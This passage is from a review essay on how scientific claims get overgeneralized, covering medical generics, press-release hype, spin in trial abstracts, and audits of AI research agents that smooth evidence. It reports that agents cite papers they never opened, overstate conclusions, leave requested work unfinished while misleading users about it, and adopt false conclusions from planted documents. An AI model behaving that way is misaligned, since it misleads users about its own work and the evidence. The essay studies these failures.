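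Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, looked for the same mismatch in medicine. They read the full text of 533 prospective studies (which follow participants forward in time) from the *Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*. They called an article "generalized" if it contained at least one present-tense claim or recommendation that extended beyond the people studied. 285 articles (53.5%) met this definition, and only five of them named a country or region in their broad claims.

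In 335 articles, the researchers mentioned limits on how far their results would generalize, but in 175 of these they generalized anyway. Only 29 of the 285 articles with generalized claims gave a reason to expect the result to hold in other countries. As in psychology, the broader claims were not based on larger or more varied samples.

Some of these claims are clearly excessive. One article called the results of a US trial "generalizable for all adults aged 30 years or older with COVID-19". Others are harder to fault, such as a claim that a vaccine against the virus EV71 is safe and highly effective in children aged 2 to 71 months, which leaves out only the country. Nationality can matter, and the review cites evidence that the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel works less well in Pacific Islanders, but it won't matter for every treatment. The reviewers also did not check whether authors had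 left out age or sex. Their figures show how often authors omit a national limit, not how often the claims are wrong.

Generics appeared in 12% of *JAMA* articles and 77% of *Lancet* articles. *JAMA* tells its authors to avoid "speculation and overgeneralization", while the *Lancet* asks its authors for a "general interpretation" of their results. The review can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effects of other differences between the journals, but it is hard to believe that *Lancet* authors simply had better grounds for generalizing.

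Expert summarizers did not correct for this. The review also covered 143 summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and 55% of them contained a generalized claim, about the same share as in the articles. The human experts in the 2025 experiment were good at not broadening claims, but there is no sign that they narrowed claims that were already too broad.

### Why researchers generalize

In *Generalization Bias in Science*, Peters and colleagues argue that researchers often overgeneralize without meaning to, because people extend results from a sample to a whole category by default, and researchers have to make an effort not to.

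Part of the argument is mathematical. A claim about a population of 100 people could be true of any of its 2^100 subsets, which is more than 10^30 and too many for anyone to consider. If a researcher considers only k yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex or being over 65, these divide the population into f = 2^k subgroups, and the claim could be true of any of 2^f combinations of them. Three characteristics give 8 subgroups and 256 combinations, and five give 32 subgroups and more than four billion combinations. Peters and colleagues conclude that people have to ignore most of the conditions on which a result might depend.

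This calculation proves less than it seems to because it counts the possible answers, not the work needed to find the right one. A researcher could check 32 subgroups one at a time. Still, no one can list every condition that might matter. Peters and colleagues accept that this makes some overgeneralization unavoidable, and they don't call that part a bias. They use the word when a researcher leaves out a limit that would have been easy to state, such as the fact that all the participants were American.

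Most of the evidence for a bias in this narrower sense comes from laypeople. Sutherland and colleagues (2015) had participants memorize statements about invented animals. Participants misremembered 63.5% of the statements about "many" animals as generics, and made the opposite mistake less often. Cimpian and colleagues (2010) found that people tended to accept "lorches have feature F" after learning that 30% of lorches had it. Other participants, who heard the generic first, expected more than 90% of lorches to have the feature.

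There is less evidence on scientists. Tversky and Kahneman (1971) found that psychologists were about as confident in averages from small samples as in averages from larger ones. DeJesus and colleagues set out to study other people's generics and were "chastened" to find unintended ones in their own papers.

A rival explanation is that bold claims help a researcher's career. In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 130,000 abstracts from *PNAS*, *Science* and *Nature* and found that those with more promotional language later received more citations and online media mentions. Peters and colleagues reply that the two explanations work together. Most scientists know that small or unusual samples are a problem and few would knowingly misreport their results, so incentives probably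 act through a habit that researchers don't notice.

That reply depends on ruling out the alternatives, but it omits one. A researcher may write "adolescents" knowing that the sample was American and expecting colleagues to understand the limit. Peters and colleagues answer that this defence could excuse any claim that later fails to hold up, and that it works only if readers do supply the missing limit. Those are good reasons to write more carefully, but they don't show that the omission was unconscious. Peters and colleagues themselves call for more experiments with scientists as participants. Whatever the psychology, the gap between *JAMA* and the *Lancet* suggests that editorial rules can have a large effect on what ends up in print.

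### Press releases and news

Researchers have also measured how overstatement passes from one text to the next. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) did the same with 582 news stories and 534 press releases from journals, including the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Nature* and *Science*.

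They looked for more direct advice than the article gave, stronger causal claims than the article made from correlational research, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals or cells. For example, an article might report that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, while the press release might claim that wine "increases" the risk. The table shows the share of press releases that exaggerated in each way, and the share of news stories that did so when the press release had and when it had not.

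| Press releases from | Type of claim | Press releases with exaggeration | News, after an exaggerated release | News, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities | Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities | Conclusion about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Journals | Causal claim | 21% | 80% | 26% |

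Much of the hype that reporters are blamed for was already in the press release. The studies are observational, so part of the association between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories could come from topics that tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. The studies measured exaggeration against the text of the research article, so their figures leave out any exaggeration in the article itself. Sumner and colleagues cite an earlier study of randomized trials that looked for favourable distortion in both abstracts and news stories. It found only four cases in which a story distorted a result when the abstract had not.

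News stories were also more likely to contain a caveat if the press release had one, with odds more than nine times higher when Sumner and colleagues pooled the two datasets. Press releases with caveats did not get less coverage, and exaggeration didn't reliably increase it. Among the journal press releases, 34% of those with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, compared with 53% of the others.

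A model summarizing an abstract does much the same job as a reporter rewriting a press release on deadline. If models behave like reporters, the wording of the abstract will matter a great deal.

### Whether abstracts are more confident than the papers

Paywalls and copyright often leave an AI system with only the abstract to read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether abstracts state results more strongly than the papers do. Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, whole articles from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. The model was asked to identify each article's main result and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly it was claimed in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles received all three ratings.

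In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating, and either the abstract or the conclusion had the highest. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

Thelwall's finding complicates Grawitsch's objection to the 2025 experiment, that authors generalize more freely in their discussion sections than in their abstracts. Both could be true, since Thelwall measured something close to certainty, and an author might speculate about wider populations in the discussion while being more careful about the main result. The 2024 medical review also suggests that abstracts can make narrower claims than full articles. More than half of its full articles had a generalized conclusion, compared with only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts in the 2025 experiment. The samples differ, though, and a full article has many more sentences in which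 a broad claim could appear.

Thelwall's result shows a risk for systems that read only abstracts, but it does not show that their answers are overconfident, because the model never wrote a summary or answered a reader's question. The model was also given all three sections at once, so its ratings may partly reflect how discussion sections usually sound rather than the wording of the one it was rating. Thelwall reasonably chose not to compare the ratings with human judgements, because the study was about how a model interprets the text. A direct test would ask a model the same question twice, once with only the abstract and once with the full article, and compare how confident the answers are.

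Abstracts in machine learning have also become less cautious over time. *SciZoom* covers 44,946 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and splits them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges were 22.8% less frequent after the release. At an average length of 177 words, abstracts went from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Hedges also declined within single conferences (31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR), so a changing mix of conferences does not explain the fall.

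The researchers suspect that AI writing tools removed the hedges. If the field's norms had become bolder, they would have expected assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" to increase, but these stayed level. Stock phrases also multiplied. "Existing methods often", for instance, became about ten times as common per paper. That is decent evidence that AI tools affected the prose of these abstracts, but the timing does not establish that they caused the loss of hedges.

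Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues (2023), who counted hedges in 2,652 *Science* articles and found a decline from 1997 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. *SciZoom* compares two periods, so it can't distinguish a sudden drop from the continuation of an older trend. It also doesn't adjust for changes in topic, and researchers may have less to hedge about if their field shifts towards topics with clear benchmark scores.

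The likely amount of AI use also suggests that other causes contributed to the drop in hedging. *SciZoom* cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues (2025) that LLMs had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to all the later papers, and the other 77.5% kept the old rate of 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words, the unmodified abstracts alone would contribute 1.46 to the overall average. The modified ones would then need to contain almost no hedges to produce the observed 1.45. AI use may have been higher at these conferences, and it may have grown since, so the calculation doesn't rule AI out. Comparing hedging rates year by year, or before and after a model edits the same abstract, would be more informative.

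### Spin in trial abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 60% of abstracts contained spin when the trial's main outcome was not statistically significant. The researchers tested whether spin misled 22 LLMs.

They used 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin, each paired with a version that Boutron and colleagues had rewritten without spin for a 2014 study. In one trial, 400 women with advanced breast cancer received treatment A or treatment B, and the main outcome was time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as B and was an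 additional option for patients. The rewritten version described A as "not more effective".

Yun and colleagues asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the spun version 3.38 points higher than the neutral one. Human experts in the 2014 study rated it only 0.71 points higher. Some of the models' gap may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts add or drop results as well as changing adjectives, but the same is true of the experts' gap.

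When asked to detect spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even models that were right more than 80% of the time gave inflated ratings when they were not asked to detect it.

Yun and colleagues also had the models rewrite each abstract at a ten- or eleven-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from these simplified versions. The gaps between spun and neutral abstracts were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points, one for each rating model. Simplification evidently did not remove the spin. It is unclear whether the models amplified it, and no human readers took part. The rating models were themselves susceptible to spin, so the gaps reflect how spin affected their ratings as well as how much spin the simplified texts contained.

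Several changes to the prompt reduced the effect on ratings. The table gives the average gap for the cancer abstracts and for a second set of 150 pairs from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions in the second set. A dash means the paper gives no figure in its text.

| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 3.38 | 1.99 |
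| With the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| With the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Check for spin, then answer | 1.14 | – |

Asking a model to check for spin and then answer in the same reply worked best on the cancer abstracts, though it helped less on the second set. Yun and colleagues tried these prompts only on the ratings. Nobody has shown that the prompts would remove spin from a simplified summary. Newer versions have also replaced the models in the study.

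It is also debatable whether the simplified versions were mistakes. A faithful plain-language version of a spun abstract should keep the abstract's conclusion. The models did roughly what the prompt asked, but their versions could still mislead a patient.

### Repeat, narrow or flag

When a paper's conclusion is broader than its evidence supports, a model summarizing it can repeat the conclusion, narrow it, or report it and point out that it goes beyond the evidence. Repeating it is faithful to the paper and requires no judgement about the evidence. This suits readers who want to know what the paper concluded, but it leaves others with a claim they usually can't check.

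A model that narrows a claim without saying so is in effect applying *JAMA*'s rules to a *Lancet* paper. The resulting sentence is often safer, but it credits the authors with a conclusion they did not draw and hides the overstatement from a reader who is trying to judge the paper. The model could also be wrong to narrow the claim, since Peters and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 review that authors may have good reasons for generalizing that they never wrote down.

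Corrections can also go too far. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract stated that treatment A "was not more effective", but the confidence interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one, so the trial did not settle whether A was more effective.

It is usually best for a summary to report the claim and point out the gap between the claim and the evidence, as long as it gives the facts that show the gap. The average model in Yun and colleagues' study was wrong about spin in a third of cases, so a model that only warned that "the authors overstate their results" would often give the warning unfairly or omit it when it was needed. A summary of the breast cancer trial could instead report that the authors considered treatment A at least as effective as B, and that the difference in time to progression was not statistically significant. Readers can check both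 statements against the abstract.

News articles tended to keep caveats that appeared in press releases. According to European Science-Media Hub's *why hype in press releases is ineffective and how to fix it* (2022), exaggerated findings were two and a half times as likely in news articles that didn't quote an independent expert. Only about 7% of the British and Dutch articles in that study quoted one.

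Flags add length, so a short summary has room only for the gaps that would change what a reader does. Flags also depend on what the source discloses. The breast cancer abstract included the hazard ratio, but most of the psychology articles did not mention their participants' race. For a paper like that, a model can only tell the reader that the paper describes a finding about people in general and does not report who took part.

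## Audits of AI agents that write research reports

A research agent is an AI system that searches for documents, reads all or part of them, and writes a report with citations. It can overgeneralize the claims of a single paper, as the summaries in the 2025 experiment did, and it also has to decide what many documents show together. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett measured how often agents overstate this combined evidence.

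A smoothed claim is a conclusion that draws on several pieces of evidence and is partly right, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Each claim is judged against the full text of the documents that the report cites. This is stricter than checking against one source, because a sentence that matches one cited paper can still fail if another cited paper disagrees. But this test accepts any overstatements in the cited documents, and an agent that cites only favourable papers can score well.

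### How combining documents leads to overstatement

An AI agent can overstate research by combining findings that are supported only separately, which Singha Roy and colleagues call unsupported composition. A report in their study recommended three techniques for making large AI models cheaper to run: dropping redundant input, sending each input through only part of the network, and stopping the computation early where possible. It claimed that together they would allow enormous models without "corresponding explosions in inference latency", meaning long waits for an answer. Each technique had cut running costs in some settings, but none of the cited documents had tested all three together, and each technique can add delays of its own.

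Agents also omit the conditions under which a result held, an error the paper calls scope expansion. In one report, an agent claimed that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, "require substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting (learning the training data too closely). It cited evidence that some image-recognition models of this type had done well with less training compute in particular comparisons. Such models often have at least as many parameters as other models, and they can overfit more when data are scarce.

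Premature closure means declaring an open question settled. One example involves federated distillation, which lets institutions such as hospitals train a model together without pooling their raw data. The report claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the known problem of data differing between institutions while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the cited documents, the method reduces this problem and the privacy risks, but performance still falls as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible.

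SmoothScore, Singha Roy and colleagues' measure, puts scope expansion and premature closure on one scale. The first is mostly an error of scope and the second mostly one of certainty, so a bad score doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

The user's question can encourage these errors. Agents smoothed more when the user asked which of two approaches "appears more promising and why", because they had to pick one and then tended to drop the qualifications that weakened their choice. They also smoothed more when asked for an overview of a topic, combining several results into one conclusion or generalizing from a single finding.

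### How SmoothScore works

SmoothScore first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini copies each one in full, including its hedges and any contrasting clause beside it, because copying only half of a balanced sentence would make the agent seem to overstate its conclusion.

GPT-5 mini then searches every cited document twice for each claim. A "support agent" collects passages that back the claim, and a "skeptic agent" collects passages that contradict or limit it. The skeptic agent also labels how each passage relates to the claim, so that limitations already stated in the claim don't count against it.

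The next step groups the passages by aspect, meaning the part of the claim they bear on, so the judge doesn't have to weigh a finding about cost against one about accuracy. Finally, the larger GPT-5 assesses how much the claim would have to change to represent the grouped evidence faithfully.

| Score | Smallest change that would make the claim faithful |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat or exception |
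| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or level of confidence, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or make it explicitly mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat claims that score 3 or more as materially smoothed. The judge may not use outside knowledge or simply count passages, and it must assess each claim by what it asserts. For example, one sound counterexample refutes "this method always works", but a few failures don't refute "this method can work".

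One report included the claim that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training". The searches found 61 supporting passages and 77 opposing ones. In one supporting paper, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. An opposing paper described a strong reasoning model trained without it, on only 1,000 examples. Although the skeptic found more passages, the claim scored only 2, because the prediction was that the method would be mainstream, not that it would be the only one. The judge asked for a caveat about tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

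### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues gave 125 questions from four collections to seven systems. Four of the systems were general models with web search: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The reports yielded 5,674 main claims. Each cell in the table gives the mean score, followed by the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

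| System | ResearcherBench (65 questions) | ScholarQA-CS2 (25) | DeepResearch Bench II (18) | ResearchRubrics (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93, 27% | 1.82, 25% | 1.83, 25% | 1.93, 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95, 29% | 1.93, 32% | 1.66, 23% | 1.83, 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36, 51% | 2.20, 45% | 2.39, 52% | 2.42, 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52, 60% | 2.30, 46% | 2.46, 54% | 2.55, 58% |
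| QUEST | 2.50, 55% | 2.67, 64% | 2.88, 68% | 2.88, 73% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57, 61% | 2.70, 68% | 2.49, 59% | 2.63, 62% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27, 93% | 3.18, 90% | 3.05, 85% | 3.23, 92% |

Across all four collections, 26% of Sol's claims were materially smoothed, compared with 50% of Opus 5.5's and 91% of Gemini's. Depending on the collection, between 22% and 36% of Gemini's claims received severe scores of 4 or 5, compared with less than 3% of Sol's.

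Gemini's prose is part of the reason. In a report on fake GPS signals, Gemini wrote that combining several sensors "ensures" that a false signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". This claim scored 4. The last part is literally true of any signal, but the claim is wrong about safety, because the cited documents describe cases in which the combined sensors failed or reacted late.

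Gemini also cited far more documents, an average of 31 to 49 per report, compared with 9 to 20 for the two OpenAI models. That could inflate its scores, since every extra document gives the skeptic another chance to find a qualification. But among reports by the same system, Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the number of cited documents and smoothing. Sol was the clearest exception, at 0.27. QUEST smoothed a good deal despite having few documents to compress, so the volume of material can't be the whole explanation.

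OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, including those in Zyskind's test of novelty judgements, but there appear to be no published SmoothScore results for them. The table is therefore evidence of how much systems can differ, but a poor guide to which company's agent is best now.

### How often agents opened what they cited

On the ResearcherBench questions, Luna opened only 95 (19%) of the 496 documents it cited. In 45 of its 65 reports, it had opened none of the documents it cited. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. A snippet that short can easily contain a paper's main result without the conditions under which it holds.

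Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited documents, or 2%, and Opus 5.5 opened about 1%. These figures may understate how much the models read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages that the models fetched in full and couldn't see how much text Claude received from the search itself. Their observations therefore don't support their remark that Sonnet 5 engaged with documents even less than Luna.

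Opening a page doesn't guarantee that an agent reads it carefully either. QUEST visited 74% of the documents it cited on these questions, far more than any other system, yet over half of its claims were materially smoothed. When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns an extract based on what QUEST was looking for. An agent that looks for support for a claim will probably get an extract that includes the support but leaves out the qualifications around it.

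*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave requested work unfinished and commonly mislead users about it. An agent that cites papers it hasn't read misleads users in much the same way, even if every sentence in its report is correct.

### Supplying the documents and asking for calibration

To test whether reading the sources in full would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In some runs, they turned off web search and put the full text of the originally cited documents in the prompt. In some runs, they added calibration instructions. These told the model to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't warrant, and avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion.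 The table gives the mean score and the share of claims scoring 3 or more.

| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.95, 29% | 2.54, 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 1.88, 26% | 2.23, 44% |
| Full documents | 1.80, 23% | 2.38, 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 1.52, 12% | 1.78, 25% |

Neither change did much by itself for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the materially smoothed claims for both models. The joint effect was also larger than the sum of the separate effects. For Luna, the instructions alone cut the share of these claims by about 4 percentage points and the documents alone by 6, while both together cut it by 17. For Sonnet 5, the cuts were 17, 10 and 36 points. This makes sense because a model can't state an experiment's conditions if it has seen only a snippet, and a model with the full paper may leave them out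 unless someone asks for them.

The instructions listed specific faults, unlike the general request for accuracy that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment. Those faults closely match the ones SmoothScore penalizes, so some improvement in that score was to be expected.

SmoothScore can't detect the opposite error. A claim that asserts too little needs no repair and scores 1, so an agent could get perfect scores by writing only that various methods can work in various settings. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only slightly fewer main claims, which is some evidence that the models hadn't just said less.

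One of the paper's examples, about how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge, is less reassuring. The original report, written by Sonnet 5 or Luna, recommended protection that is "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", and scored 4 because the cited evidence also showed hard freezing to be effective. The version with documents and instructions recommended protecting the important parts of the network by freezing, masking, isolation or soft constraints, and scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues write that the central takeaway remained the same, but the first version chose between two kinds of protection and the second accepted both. If the evidence doesn't favour either kind, the second answer is better, but it is also less useful to someone who has to build the system, and SmoothScore doesn't measure that usefulness.

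A separate test suggests that the evidence from the searches can also improve reports in other ways. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their ResearcherBench reports without web search, and GPT-5 graded the results against the benchmark's expert-written criteria. Revising with no new material raised scores by only 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5. Revising with the passages SmoothScore had collected raised them by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Supplying the full documents raised scores slightly less and took five to ten times as much text.

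### How far to trust the scores

Two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims without knowing which system wrote each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The GPT-5 judge agreed with one of them, Annotator 1, almost as often (56% and 93%). The judge is therefore about as good as a second person at ranking claims.

The judge's scores work less well for counting smoothed claims. Of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, Annotator 1 scored only 62% that high. If that rate held for every system, counting only the claims that Annotator 1 confirmed would lower the share of materially smoothed claims from 91% to about 57% for Gemini, from 50% to about 31% for Opus 5.5, and from 26% to about 16% for Sol. These are not corrected estimates, because Annotator 1 may also have objected to claims that the judge passed, and the paper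 doesn't report how many.

The judge's errors probably don't affect all the systems equally. The 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini. Annotator 1 gave Luna's claims a mean score of 1.96 and Gemini's 2.71, while the judge gave them 1.71 and 3.04. The judge was more lenient with Luna and harsher with Gemini, which made the gap between them almost twice as wide. The order was the same, but the results table may overstate the differences between systems.

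The researchers' tests with other judges don't support the suspicion that a judge from OpenAI favours OpenAI's agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the three systems in the same order, and both found a wider gap between Luna and Gemini than Annotator 1 did. But both were much harsher overall, with Sonnet 4.5 giving Gemini's claims a mean of 4.42. The headline share of smoothed claims could have been far higher with a different judge, which is another reason to treat the percentages as a comparison between systems under one strict judge.

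The choice of questions also raises the figures. The researchers used every question in two of the collections because those already required work across many documents. From the other two they kept only questions that required a lot of synthesis and had no single correct answer: 18 of 66 in DeepResearch Bench II and 17 of 101 in ResearchRubrics. This selection suits a study of smoothing, but an agent has much less to smooth when a user asks for the date of a trial or the dose of a drug. The percentages also cover only a report's main conclusions, not the individual findings beneath them, so the finding that half of Opus 5.5's conclusions were materially smoothed does not imply the same rate for its sentences.

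### What citation checks find

Most audits do a simpler check of whether the cited pages support the claim. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran this check on nine search and research systems in August 2025, using 303 questions. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it.

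Comparing the grids gives several measures. In the paper's worked example, an answer contains seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 40%. A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, including those the answer doesn't cite for it.

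Among the deep research modes, the share of relevant statements without support ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. The 97.5% figure seems to conflict with Perplexity's citation accuracy of 58% in the same table, since an accurate citation implies a supported statement. Both figures can probably be right only because the judge classed more than three-quarters of Perplexity's statements as irrelevant to the question, which excluded them from the 97.5% calculation. The judge's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). All of these systems are more than a year old.

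DeepTRACE comes closest to measuring smoothing with its 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. It counts an answer as one-sided if it contains only points in favour or only points against. GPT-5's deep research mode was one-sided in 55% of cases and Microsoft's Copilot in 95%. Fewer than 20% of the deep research answers were both one-sided and very confidently worded, so an agent can evidently leave out half of a debate while using moderate language.

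A much larger audit covered Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above ordinary search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews, and checked 98,020 claims against the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported: 7.0% had no basis in any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed. Petrova (2026) publicized the overall figure in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

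Even 11% may overstate Google's error rate. The researchers couldn't check social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school closures had also changed between the search and the check.

The figure may be too low for judging scope, though. Xu and colleagues found only "vague" support for a further 4.4% of claims but counted these as consistent with their sources. Their example is a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and another gave a typical length. Carrying a result from one year to the next removes a limit on its scope. Counting vague support as a failure would raise the rate to 15.4%.

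Support rates also depend heavily on the questions asked and how support is checked. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Xu and colleagues had found about 95% support for health claims, but they had only 74 health overviews, from trending searches, and counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic patient questions and checked statements against their own citations. Their classifier was stricter than human readers, but they corrected for this in the 56.7% estimate.

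Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy had no relation to how well the citations supported the statements. A statement can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* by giving research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, credible-looking documents with false conclusions. The agents sometimes adopted those conclusions, and defences applied before and after the research made this less common but did not prevent it entirely.

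### Why a supported claim can still be smoothed

The figures of 11% for AI Overviews and 50% for Opus 5.5 are a poor guide to which is more reliable, because the first covers small factual claims about sport, entertainment and other topics, while the second covers the main conclusions of research reports. The two audits also cover different kinds of error. For example, Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning generalizes to new situations, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, "tends to memorize training data". The documents it cited solidly supported both halves, so a citation checker would probably pass the sentence. SmoothScore gave it a 4 because other cited evidence showed that fine-tuning can generalize too and sometimes does better.

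Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tried to catch this kind of case by checking separately whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The first of their two measures is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second reflects how lopsided the conflict is. A claim with three supporting documents and one contradicting document scores 1/4, and the measure is the average of these scores over all claims. In tests on 2,293 examples, the method was right about whether there was a conflict 93% of the time.

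The researchers then had three smaller models write short reports from conflicting passages. Between 50% and 56% of the reports' claims agreed with one passage but conflicted with at least one other. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts made little difference. The share fell from 51.3% to 50.2% with GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% with Qwen3.

This seems to contradict Singha Roy and colleagues, who found that similar instructions worked well once the model had the documents. The models differ, but the scoring is a likelier explanation. Suppose a report says that one study found a benefit and another found none. ConflictScore splits this into two claims and marks both down because some document contradicts each one, even though the report is balanced. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their result. SmoothScore avoids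 the problem with its rule of copying a conclusion together with its counterpart.

ConflictScore also misses some of the most common forms of two of the three patterns. If several papers each test one technique, none of them contradicts a claim about using the techniques together. If every study of a drug enrolled only adults, none contradicts a claim about "patients", so ConflictScore doesn't detect that the claim should be limited to adults. It even counts a document as supportive when the document backs only part of a claim.

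It also does not distinguish good sources from bad ones. In another experiment, models reconsidered their answers to factual questions after seeing which documents conflicted. This corrected between 37% and 74% of the wrong answers on questions with conflicts, depending on the model, and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. In one such error, the model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages claimed that chewing it was illegal too.

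The citation check in *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark for research reports, takes some account of scope. The checker has to preserve a claim's conditions, scale, dates and qualifications, and it can return "partial" when a source supports only one part of the claim. Several sources may support a claim jointly, but the checker may not supply a missing premise. Under that rule, the claim about three cost-saving techniques should fail unless some source shows that their benefits add together.

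## Studies of how readers and models interpret broad claims

Many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralization were changes of tense, such as "reduced" becoming "reduces". Such a change does harm only if readers draw a broader conclusion from it. Several experiments have tested this by showing people the same finding in different wordings.

### How the 2026 survey worked

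The most detailed of these studies is the 2026 survey by Peters and colleagues, *Generics in science communication*. It used 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, nine from psychology and nine from biomedicine. Each conclusion was written as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each version.

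Participants rated each conclusion on three five-point scales. The generalizability scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The credibility scale measured how believable the conclusion seemed to them, and the impact scale measured how likely they were to do something with it, such as read more or share it.

The analysis covered 432 people: 192 laypeople and 240 experts, including 136 psychologists and 65 biomedical researchers. "Layperson" meant someone with at most an undergraduate degree, and all but 13 of the laypeople had one, so the results provide little evidence about readers who never went to university. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through their ordinary chat windows.

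### Effects on ratings

The table shows how ratings of the other two wordings differed from ratings of generics, averaged over people and models. All six differences were statistically significant.

| Wording | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Readers took generics to apply more widely, by about a third of a point. The effects on credibility and impact were much smaller. The next table shows how much each group's ratings differed from laypeople's across all three wordings.

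| Group | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
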